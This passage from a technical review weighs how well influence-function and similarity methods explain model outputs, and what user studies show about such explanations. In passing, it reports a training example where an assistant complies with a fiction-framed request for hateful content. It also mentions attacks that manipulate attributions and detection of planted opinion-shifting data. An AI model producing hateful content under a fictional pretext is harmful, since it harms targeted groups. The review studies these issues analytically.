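The cosine of gradients also has a built-in advantage, because each gradient depends on the example's label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that this score is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. With only two classes, the second factor is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, no image from the wrong class can outrank one from the right class. The score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that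 the top example affected the output.

They require matching classes because, they argue, users who see a dog offered as the reason for "cat" will think the model has made a mistake and start to ignore it even when it is accurate. They cite research in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but they did not test whether an odd example has the same effect as an actual error.

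### Choosing a set of examples

All these tests judge examples one at a time. In January 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, proposed a score for the whole selection. Their idea is that if a few training examples account for an output, some mixture of their gradients should resemble the gradient of the test example. Write g for the test gradient, a₁, …, aₖ for the gradients of the k selected examples, and t₁, …, tₖ for weights that are never negative and add up to one. The score, in decibels, is

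10 log₁₀ ( E‖g‖² / E‖g − Σ tᵢaᵢ‖² ),

where E is an average over test examples. At 0 dB, the mixture is no better a reconstruction than a vector of zeros. At 10 dB the squared error is a tenth as large, and at −10 dB it is ten times larger.

They fine-tuned three small language models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters each and Qwen 2.5 with half a billion, on a set of instructions and responses. They then chose 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples from about 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 test examples. To rank the candidates, they used DataInf, LESS (which compares gradients) and keyword search with BM25. The results for ten examples were:

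| Selection rule | DataInf and LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute score | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | +22.2 dB |
| Most supportive | −21.5 and −21.8 dB | – |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Smallest absolute score | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

By this measure, the usual practice of showing the top of an influence ranking is far worse than showing random examples. The top of the list often contained several nearly identical prompts, so Schoenegger and Roth also tried selecting from the 100 highest-ranked examples to cover a wider variety. This raised the scores of the gradient-based methods by a few decibels, but they remained far below the score for random choice. For keyword search, a mix of rank and coverage raised the score to 30 dB.

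The comparison with random choice is less damaging than it looks, because the gap probably reflects gradient length at least as much as relevance. The weights must add up to one, so a mixture of very long gradients generally can't be made short enough to match a short one. An error of −22 dB is only possible if some of the selected gradients are more than ten times as long as a typical test gradient.

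The same constraint helps explain why the least influential examples beat random ones. A mixture that is nearly the vector of zeros scores close to 0 dB. Schoenegger and Roth consider it desirable that these examples rank high, because removing them would be least likely to change the prediction. This seems unconvincing, since an example whose removal changes nothing may be harmless to show but doesn't explain the output.

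To test the score, they trained each model for one step on a selection and checked whether this made the original output more probable than a step on random examples did. The score's rank correlation with this result was only 0.09 across all selections. Among selections above 0 dB it was 0.58, which they take as support for the score. But when those selections are separated by method, the correlation is positive only for keyword search, at 0.48 to 0.53 depending on the model. For DataInf and LESS it is negative in all three models, between −0.06 and −0.42.

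Schoenegger and Roth call relevance necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they can't tell whether the gradient-based methods scored badly because the influence estimates were wrong. They also say it would take dedicated user studies, which they did not attempt, to show whether any of these selections is useful to people.

### A simulator in place of a reader

An automatic test can come closer to measuring usefulness by giving the examples to a second model and checking whether it then predicts the first model's outputs better. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *FASTIF*, after making influence functions much faster to compute. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of over 390,000 sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Before the speedup, finding the most influential pairs for a single test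 example took more than two hours.

FastIF gets part of its speed-up by computing influence only for the training examples nearest to the test example in the model's final representation. To see what this filter misses, Guo and colleagues also ranked the whole training set by influence for 100 test examples. The filter kept about 20% of the top-ranked examples from that full ranking with 5,000 candidates, and about 60% with 50,000. Random filters of the same sizes would have kept about 1.5% and 15%.

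Influential examples are therefore much more common among the nearest neighbours than in the rest of the data, but a filter that keeps only the 5,000 nearest still loses four out of five of them. The fastest setting, which took about a minute and a half per test example on four processors, kept only 1,000 candidates, so it must lose at least as many. Guo and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the fast scores and the full ones, but these correlations don't measure the loss, because the fast version doesn't score the examples that the filter removes.

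For ten test examples, they also removed up to 100 training examples at a time and retrained the model. The loss generally rose after they removed supporting examples and fell after they removed opposing ones, and the effects were similar whether they used the fast or the full ranking. The examples that the fast ranking misses may therefore matter little to someone who wants to change an output. They matter more for an explanation, because the filter keeps only training examples that resemble the test example. It is most likely to drop influential examples that look nothing like the test example, which might teach a user something unexpected.

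For the test of explanations, Guo and colleagues trained a simulator, a second model whose job is to predict the outputs of the first. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the simulator on the same inputs as the original model, but replaced the labels with the original model's predictions.
2. For a test example, they measured the simulator's loss in predicting what the original model would output.
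3. They fine-tuned the simulator on a single training example, either influential or random, with its true label.
4. They measured the loss again, and counted any fall as a sign that the example explained the output.

Guo and colleagues repeated this for 20 test examples, half of which the original model had got wrong, with 50 learning rates and ten different fine-tuning examples of each kind. Supporting examples improved the simulator's prediction when the original model was right, and examples that opposed the true label improved it when the original model was wrong. Overall, these effects were larger than the effects of random examples, and they conclude that influential examples can serve as explanations.

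This is weak evidence about a human reader because the experiment mostly rechecks the influence scores. The simulator learns by gradient steps and, as in the tail-patch test, one step changes the loss by roughly a product of gradients, which is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian. The simulator has also trained on the same inputs as the original model, with mostly the same labels, so its gradients are probably similar. If a score indicates that training on an example makes an output more likely in the original model, training the simulator on that example will tend to do the same.

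The simulator learns from an example by taking a gradient step, whereas a person reads the two sentences, looks for something in common with the test example and guesses at a rule. An odd sentence pair with a large gradient might therefore change the simulator a lot without helping a reader. It is also possible that a list suggesting the wrong rule could mislead a reader but have no effect on the simulator.

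The design also makes the task easier than the usual test of simulatability, which uses new inputs. Guo and colleagues evaluated the simulator on the same test example for which they had chosen the influential data. The useful examples were supporting ones if the original model was right and opposing ones if it was wrong, so someone trying to predict the output wouldn't yet know which list to consult.

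There is better evidence for using FastIF to correct errors. Guo and colleagues tested the MultiNLI model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. They picked ten validation examples from HANS, found the MultiNLI training examples that most supported the right answers, and took a gradient step on ten of those. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. Average accuracy rose by more than 5.8%, about 2.5% more than from training on the validation examples directly.

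Choosing the supporting examples from new data instead raised accuracy by more than 5.9% on HANS and 2.7% on ANLI, a set of adversarial sentence pairs for the same task. These gains were about 2.8% and 1.7% larger than those from training on the validation examples. On Amazon-WILDS, where the test data differ in kind from the training data, supporting examples had little effect. On the part of HANS where the two sentences share their words, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve.

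These gains are consistent with what Schioppa and colleagues later found when they corrected individual mistakes. The gains show that the scores can be used to pick useful training data, but the correction did not require anyone to read or understand the examples.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read examples as text, so it is closer to a user's position than a simulator that trains on them. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the top training example for 1,000 queries to each of two models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The judge saw the query and the examples chosen by LoRIF and by LoGRA, an earlier method that also compares compressed gradients. It did not see the influence scores. It rated each example from 1 (completely irrelevant) through 3 (same broad topic) to 5 (nearly identical problem or task).

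| Model | Average rating, LoRIF | Average rating, LoGRA | Rated 1, LoRIF | Rated 1, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 3.04 | 2.49 | 17.8% | 31.7% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 2.91 | 2.24 | 16.0% | 41.3% |

LoRIF did better than the other method by this standard, but at least half of the comparisons were ties, partly because the two methods often returned the same example. Even LoRIF averaged about 3, which means its top example typically shared only a broad topic with the query.

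The ratings measure how related two texts look to Claude. Li and colleagues collected no human ratings, so how far people would agree is unknown, and they warn that the judge may have systematic preferences of its own. They also compared the ratings for OLMo 3 with the tail-patch test, which takes one training step on the retrieved examples:

| Method | Average relevance rating | Rise in probability |
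|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Choosing by similarity gave more relevant-looking examples than LoGRA, but a step on them had only about a quarter of the effect.

One case suggests that a relevance judge could undervalue informative examples that are off topic. For many queries on sensitive subjects, LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same training example first. In it, a user asks for a hateful monologue, using fiction as a pretext, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries did not resemble that request; one was about the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and another about legal negligence. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying, though this is still a guess. If they are right, the example may be the most informative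 one on the list, but a relevance judge would probably mark it down for being off topic.

### Language models as study participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley used language models in place of human participants in studies of explanations. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models that accept both text and images. The models received the task and an explanation and had to make the same kind of decision as the human participants. The rank correlation between the models' and the people's rankings of the explanation types averaged 0.65, and the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

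Only one of the studies used training examples as explanations. Participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They had either no help, an AI prediction with scores for the important features, or an AI prediction with the two nearest training examples. They were most accurate with the nearest examples and least accurate with the feature scores.

All 14 models had a positive correlation with this order, but nine scored 0.5. With three conditions, a score of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions in the ranking were swapped, and a random order would score 0.5 or better half the time. The confidence interval was entirely above zero for only eight models. Because the condition without help also left out the AI's prediction, the comparison can't separate the value of the examples from the value of the prediction.

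In a version of the task with short biographies, the models could identify the person's profession so well without help that an explanation could improve their accuracy only slightly. Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results. Language models have become more capable since the original human studies, so the same problem will probably affect more tasks.

The overall average also needs some care, because one of its figures doesn't compare the models' ranking with a human one. That figure, from a study of advice to rejected loan applicants, is the correlation between how cheap a plan was and how willing the model was to follow it. People had shown the same general tendency. The average also includes a study where health professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data, in which two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order.

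According to Kenny and colleagues, the method should rank two explanations correctly even if the language model's average response to each is wrong, as long as the errors differ by less than the human averages do. Explanations of very different types are therefore the easiest to rank. Influence-based and nearest-neighbour explanations both show a few training examples, so any difference in how much they help people may be too small for this method to detect. None of the five studies included an influence-based explanation.

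Collecting more responses doesn't remove this problem. With 100 responses, the models on average recovered 93.4% of the pairwise orderings from their own full results, which shows that they were self-consistent but not that their results matched people's. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which explanations to test with people first, and do not expect it to replace user studies.

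## How an inaccurate list of examples can look convincing

Readers of an influence-based explanation never see how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the listed examples. They can only compare those examples with the input, so a list of examples that resemble the input will usually seem right.

This check can miss inaccurate scores, because a list can resemble the input for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

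Sometimes the search method guarantees that an inaccurate list will look convincing. FastIF scores only the training examples nearest to the test example, so even if a bug replaced the scores with random numbers, all five examples on the list would still be near neighbours of the test example.

Labels have a similar effect. A two-class logistic regression whose parameters are all zero gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each for every photograph, so it can't distinguish them. But the cosine of gradients still ranks training examples with the matching label higher because, as Hanawa and colleagues showed, it depends on the labels as well as the inputs. If someone asks why a photograph counts as a "cat", the top of the list will be the training cats whose pixels are most similar to it.

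Shared wording can have the same effect in text. The input parameters for a rare word receive gradients only from texts that contain the word, so two texts that share it have overlapping gradients even if they have nothing else in common. A passage can also state the fact in question while barely affecting the model's answer.

An error in the Hessian doesn't necessarily make the list look random. An influence function ranks training examples by the dot product of their gradients with a single vector, H⁻¹∇L(t, θ₀). Even if that vector is wrong, the top examples are still the ones whose gradients extend farthest in some direction, so they may well have something in common.

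In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this effect in a related setting. They studied neurons rather than influence scores, but they too ranked texts by a dot product. They picked random neurons from BERT's final layer and took the ten sentences that most activated each one. They did the same for random directions in the space of BERT's sentence representations, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

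| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A clear pattern was therefore not evidence that the direction meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the sentences at the far end of almost any direction alike. The patterns also depended on the collection of text. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one collection and sentences about dated historical events in another. Gradients probably cluster similarly, though this experiment did not test them.

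### What the reader adds

Even after seeing a resemblance, most people want to know why the model gave its output. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use research on how people explain behaviour to infer how they are likely to interpret different kinds of explanation. They argue that people understand behaviour as a chain in which something in the world causes an internal representation, which then leads to the action. People also compare what happened with a contrast case, in which something was different.

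Showing readers an influential training example gives them a cause but not the representation that the model learned from it. According to Jacovi and colleagues, readers infer the representation by looking for a property that the example shares with the input and assuming that the model learned to use it.

Their example is a classifier that sorts animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger. A reader might conclude that the classifier recognises the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore. If the classifier wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger image, the reader may instead look for what separates the lion from the tiger. Nothing in the explanation shows whether the similarities or the differences matter.

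This is a theoretical analysis of an imagined reader, so it doesn't show how many real readers reason this way. It also uses an unusual definition of success. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with a picture of the model that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't required, so an inaccurate list can succeed as long as nobody looks at a case that would expose it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want people to be able to question the model and try contrast cases, and a list of five examples doesn't allow that.

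In a constructed example, a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf in snow as "wolf", and the explanation consists of five training photographs of wolves in snow. One reader concludes that the classifier recognises wolves, and another that it recognises snow. The list fits both conclusions equally well because all six photographs show both a wolf and snow. Contrast cases, such as wolves without snow, could help readers tell which conclusion is right.

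A list like this could also come from worthless scores. Suppose 95% of the wolf photographs in the training set contain snow. A method that only matched labels, and so picked five wolf photographs at random, would return five with snow about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Even when the scores are accurate, a list full of snowy photographs doesn't show that the classifier uses snow. For example, if the classifier is a logistic regression with just two features, "wolf" and "snow", each either present or absent, the gradient product of two photographs is the product of their prediction errors times the number of features they share. An input with both features shares two with a photograph of a wolf in snow and one with a photograph of a wolf on grass. If those two photographs have equal prediction errors, the snowy one gets twice the score, even when the classifier's weight for snow is zero.

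New photographs can separate the two explanations:

| New photograph | If the classifier relies on the animal | If it relies on the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Another wolf in snow | "wolf" | "wolf" |
| Wolf on grass | "wolf" | Probably another label |
| Dog in snow | "dog" | "wolf" |
| Snowy field without an animal | Low confidence in "wolf" | "wolf" |

The explanation shows photographs like the one in the top row, which are useless for this purpose. A real classifier might rely on both features, and its confidence on the wolf on grass and the dog in snow would then indicate how much each contributes.

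### Lists in published figures

Most people first see influence-based explanations in research papers, which have room for only a few. If a method gives a sensible-looking list for one output in five, a researcher who looks through 30 outputs will find about six such lists, enough to fill a figure. This can happen without dishonesty, because a figure is supposed to show a method working. Some researchers do publish lists that look wrong, such as the one for a bird in which Basu and colleagues found a deer.

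Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) handle this problem better than most in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. One figure compares the training images that several methods select for a generated image, and in the caption they note that their own method better matches the poses of buses and the number of skiers. But they also test whether the selected images were influential by retraining the model without them.

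A list of examples can mislead because someone chose flattering cases or because someone manipulated the influence scores behind it. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) reports successful attacks that change the output of influence functions for logistic regression models.

### When resemblance is evidence

Resemblance is still some evidence of influence. Similar inputs with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so a training step that lowers the loss on one will usually lower it on the other. For an exact copy, the gradient product is the squared length of a single gradient, which can't be negative. If we knew nothing about a model except its training data, similar examples would be a reasonable first guess at what influenced a prediction.

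Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (2023). Their method ranks the training images of the test image's class by their similarity to the test image, using features that a separate network learned without labels. It doesn't use the model being explained. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked images whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average.

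With the similarity method, removing at most 1,280 training images was enough for 55% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 28% for TRAK with 20 trained networks and 31% for datamodels built from 10,000 networks. Datamodels built from 300,000 networks did better than the similarity method. Singla and colleagues also tried changing the labels of the selected images instead of removing them. Changing fewer than 30 labels was enough for 47% of the test images with the similarity method, 20% with TRAK using 100 networks, and 50% with the largest datamodels.

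So the images that look relevant often are relevant, at least as a group. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so 1,280 is about a quarter of a class. Removing the quarter of the airplanes that most resemble a test airplane ought to hurt the prediction, but that doesn't show that the five at the top of the list had much effect. Singla and colleagues also found it critical to rank only images of the right class, which would exclude examples like the photographs of dogs that helped a network recognise a fish.

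Wang and colleagues got a more mixed result for image generators. They used a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs and 110 images that it had generated. For each generated image and each method, they removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images and trained a new model from scratch. The table gives the rise in the new model's loss on the generated image, in thousandths:

| Training images chosen by | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
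|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity of pixels | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Similarity of DINO features | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| DataInf | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Their own method | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

DINO is a general-purpose image model with no connection to the generator. Removing the nearest neighbours it found had far more effect than removing random images and, at 4,000 removals, more effect than removing TRAK's choices. DataInf, an influence-function method, was barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues attributed this to its approximation of the inverse Hessian, which suits lightly fine-tuned models better than models trained from scratch. The two best methods were D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK whose success nobody has explained theoretically, and Wang and colleagues' own method, which makes the generator forget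 the image and then checks which training images it represents worse.

The table also shows that "similar" can mean several things. Pixel similarity was almost useless, while DINO feature similarity was a good guide. A person's sense of resemblance may not be any closer to DINO similarity than to pixel similarity.

Resemblance is a poorer guide when the influence is on style. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) set up a benchmark in which the source is known, because each generator was fine-tuned on a few chosen images. Similarity did well above chance, although the paper warns that visual similarity is not equivalent to influence. When Wang and colleagues used part of the benchmark, similarity features adapted to the task matched their method for generators fine-tuned on objects but did clearly worse for those fine-tuned on an artist's style, sometimes picking images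 of the same objects instead of images in the same style. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes generated images to groups of training images, found that similarity was competitive at ranking the groups but usually weaker at identifying the top one.

An odd-looking list can be useful too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may reveal wrong labels, or training data from a different domain than the test example. It may also reveal a fault in the method, as when influence functions keep returning the same few images with unusually large gradients. People are more likely to investigate a strange list than a sensible-looking one, so errors that produce sensible-looking lists probably go unnoticed for longer.

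### Controls

To find out whether a convincing list reflects more than resemblance, researchers can compute the list again from an untrained model, compare it with plain nearest neighbours, repeat the training run, or delete the listed examples and retrain. These checks test the scores or the ranking, but they would not show whether the wolf classifier relies on snow. Testing that requires new photographs.

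The model randomization test of Hanawa and colleagues checks whether a method ranks training examples differently when an untrained model replaces the trained one. Influence functions and the other gradient methods passed. Distance across all of a network's hidden layers failed even though it uses the network, with correlations above 0.7 between the two rankings on two data sets.

The correlations cover the ranking of all the training examples, so they don't show whether the untrained network's top five would look just as convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used a stricter control to test heat maps. It shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A network trained this way learns nothing about cats or wolves, so a list that looks equally good for it would be poor evidence that the original network had learned the right thing.

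A match with an untrained model doesn't prove that a list is wrong, however. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed scores from networks with random parameters and compared them with the results of retraining. Scores from TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had an LDS above zero. For GPT-2, TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18 for the effects of the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.16 for scores computed afterwards. Influence scores therefore partly reflect the data and the network's architecture, even before the network is trained on those data. Scores computed at that stage can indicate what training tends to do, but not the peculiarities of one trained model.

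The results of Singla and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues show why influence methods need to be compared with a nearest-neighbour baseline. If an influence method's list does no better than a similarity search in a deletion test, there is little reason to believe the extra calculation added anything. The similarity search must itself be good, because DataInf would look good next to one that compared pixels.

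When K and Søgaard retrained a model and changed only the random starting parameters, the top tenths of the two influence-function rankings shared about 26% of their examples, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The overlap was 56% for TracIn and 62% for representer points. They also found that small changes in the damping altered the influence scores a lot. Varying the damping could therefore be a faster check, since it requires no retraining.

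An unstable list is a poor basis for general conclusions, but a stable list can still be wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST tests, which varied the starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.003 for the cosine of gradients and 0.33 for the actual effect of leaving the example out. The estimates were thus far more consistent than the effects they were supposed to estimate. A researcher who saw the same examples in every run could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

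In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) define influence using a statistical test of whether an example makes a detectable difference, given the randomness of training. Their method needs only one training run, and they report that it reliably found planted examples that had shifted the opinions expressed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The most direct test of a list is to remove its examples and retrain the model, but this needs a suitable comparison. Removing any group of examples that resemble the input is likely to affect the output somewhat. If the list is accurate, removing its examples should raise the loss more than removing equally similar examples that the method ranked low. Bouadi and colleagues came close to this by comparing high-scoring shortcut tasks with random shortcut tasks. Researchers often compare only with random examples from the whole training set, which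 mostly confirms that similar examples matter.

Deletion and the untrained-model control can also give different results. The method of Singla and colleagues doesn't use the model being explained, so its list would be the same for an untrained network, but removing the listed images changed the predictions of retrained networks. Those images did matter for networks trained on that data set. However, the list would also be the same for two trained networks that gave the photograph different labels, so it can't explain why the labels differed.

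## Experiments that showed people influential examples

Few researchers have shown influential training examples to people and measured the effect. One experiment had 200 participants, but others were much smaller. Most of the experiments recorded people's opinions of a model or an explanation, and only one tested whether people could find out what was wrong with a model.

### Recommending a faulty model

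Adebayo and colleagues ran the experiment with 200 participants to find out whether explanations would help someone like the engineer whose arthritis model relies on a hospital tag. They deliberately made faulty models by adding a spurious signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one case, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to sort X-rays by age group. They made similar models for knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

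They then checked whether each model relied on its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model now assigned to the class linked with it. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to that class. For a sound model, fewer than 10% could switch for every signal and every class.

The participants judged classifiers of dog breeds. Of the 200, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 reported major familiarity with the field, and 99 had limited familiarity or none. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median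 ratings were:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences between the average rating for each explanation and the average for predictions alone. Concept scores estimate how strongly a class depends on a feature defined beforehand, so they suit a person who already suspects a particular feature.

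Without a warning, participants who saw influential examples gave significantly lower ratings to the faulty model, as they should have, but also to the sound one. With a warning, the examples made no significant difference to either rating. The examples therefore seem to have made some people more cautious without helping them tell a faulty model from a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively without a warning, and that only concept scores did when there was a warning.

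These results are somewhat uncertain because neither of the paper's statistical analyses directly compares the sound model with the faulty one, and the paper gives no effect sizes. Two sets of ratings with the same median can also have different averages. Participants who were warned and saw only predictions gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one, so a one-point difference may not mean much.

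The experiment also can't show whether the problem lay in the scores or in how people read the examples. To make influence practical to compute, Adebayo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to imitate each network and calculated influence scores for the regression instead. The regression's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Its influence rankings had average rank correlations of 0.88 with those from representer points and 0.76 with those from TracIn, but the methods could agree and all be inaccurate.

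Another possibility is that participants mostly judged the predictions. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw heat maps, not influential examples, and relied more on whether the predicted breeds were right than on the explanations. Judging a model by its predictions fails when the model relies on a spurious signal, because it can still be right about every image a tester sees.

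### Why a faulty model's list can look better

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the lists automatically, using a measure that Hanawa and colleagues had proposed, the share of the top training examples that belong to the same class as the test example. This share went up when the model relied on a spurious signal, although a high share should be reassuring. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure may give "illusory confidence" in a faulty model.

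The rise probably comes from how a spurious signal works. Suppose a reliable model uses the bones in an X-ray of a young child's hand. Its five most influential training images might be four hands from the same age group and one from the next, because neighbouring age groups look alike. For a model that relies on the tag, the five might all be tagged X-rays. Since only one age group had tags in training, all five would have the right label. Someone who judged the two models by whether the labels matched would prefer the faulty one.

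Someone who noticed the tags could still spot the fault, but only if the image they were examining also had a tag. For images without the signal, a statistical test of the class shares found no difference between sound and faulty models. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to compute influence for an input that contains the signal they suspect. This helps confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't help the engineer in their example, who has no reason to suspect the tag.

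### Information that people may not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticized that paper's automatic measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. The measures compare explanations from sound and faulty models, but they do so differently for each type of explanation, so a value for heat maps can't be compared with a value for influential examples. It is also hard to tell what counts as a bad value. In a simulated test, ideal heat maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals, and heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

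Cardozo and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. They score the explanation by the classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, where guessing would achieve 50%. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on computer-generated images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

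They tried three types of explanation: heat maps, influential examples from TracIn, and concept extraction, which reads features such as shape from the network's internal values. The accuracies were:

| Images and signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
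| 3D shapes, small square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

So the influential examples contained information about the fault. For the flat shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 86% of the time even when the image had no signal and belonged to a class that had never appeared with the signal in training.

These results don't contradict the user study. Cardozo and colleagues had no human participants and did not re-examine the ratings, and they acknowledge that people often can't perceive the information their classifier uses. The classifier also had a large advantage over the engineer. It was trained on 140 models labeled with the correct answer, and the faulty ones all had the same signal as the models in the test. The engineer has only one model, with no label. An explanation can therefore contain evidence of a fault that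 a trained classifier detects and a person misses.

### Trust and understanding

*Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment in which people could check a prediction against training examples, presented as facts. Some examples had high influence on the prediction and others low. Seeing the examples significantly raised people's trust in the predictions, but only when the examples had high influence and the model performed well. The paper's explanation is that people could then justify their decisions with facts more similar to the case being predicted.

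Trust didn't rise for a model that performed badly, which is a good sign. But if similarity persuaded people, a list of nearest neighbours might have worked just as well. Comparing high-influence with low-influence examples can't rule this out, because influential examples are often also more similar to the input.

Trust can also rise without any gain in understanding. Suppose a model is right about 90 cases out of 100, and people accept 70% of its outputs whether they are right or wrong. They accept 63 right outputs and 7 wrong ones. If seeing a list of examples raises their acceptance rate to 80%, they accept 72 right outputs and 8 wrong ones. They now make more correct decisions, if rejecting a right output counts as a mistake. Yet they are no better at telling which outputs are wrong, and telling them that the model is usually right might have had the same effect. If the examples had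 improved their understanding, they would accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, or better predict what the model would do with a new input.

The effect on trust isn't consistent either. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, influential examples made people who received no warning less willing to recommend even a sound model. The tasks and questions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they give little basis for saying whether influential examples generally raise or lower trust.

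### Examples chosen for contrast

A list that contains only supporting examples gives people nothing to compare them with. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, try to solve this problem by sorting influential examples into four groups:

- Support: examples with the predicted label that support the prediction.
- Support by contrast: examples with another label that also support it, by showing what that other class looks like.
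- Oppose: examples with another label that count against the prediction.
- Oppose by contrast: examples with the predicted label that count against it.

AIDE keeps the examples with unusually large scores and chooses a few from each group that are influential, similar to the input and different from one another. Users see the two supporting groups if they consider the prediction correct, the "support" and "oppose" groups if it is ambiguous, and all four if it is wrong. Nematov and colleagues gave similarity a weight of 0.8 and influence only 0.2, so the examples will tend to look relevant whether or not the scores are accurate.

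One of their cases shows how contrast could help. A model that separates dogs from fish had labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting dogs all appeared with people, but the supporting fish did not, which suggested that the model took people as a sign of a dog. The supporting dogs alone would have suggested a less specific hypothesis. The researchers then found other photographs of fish with people that the model had misclassified, but a fair test would also count the ones it labelled correctly.

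Thirty-three unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, took part in the user study of AIDE. After being told how AIDE works, they saw its explanations for a correct prediction, a wrong one and an ambiguous one. Thirty-one agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 agreed for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. All 33 said that the contrast improved their understanding. Agreement was therefore lower for the wrong and ambiguous predictions, where a user would most need an explanation.

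These are opinions about understanding, and the volunteers did no task that could have tested those opinions. Nematov and colleagues themselves mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system.

The study also had no comparison condition, because the researchers were concerned that volunteers might favour the new method if they worked out which one it was. But volunteers who see only one method, after a lesson on how it works, can guess just as easily what the researchers hope to hear. Randomly assigning each volunteer one kind of explanation, without saying which was new, would have reduced this problem and allowed a comparison.

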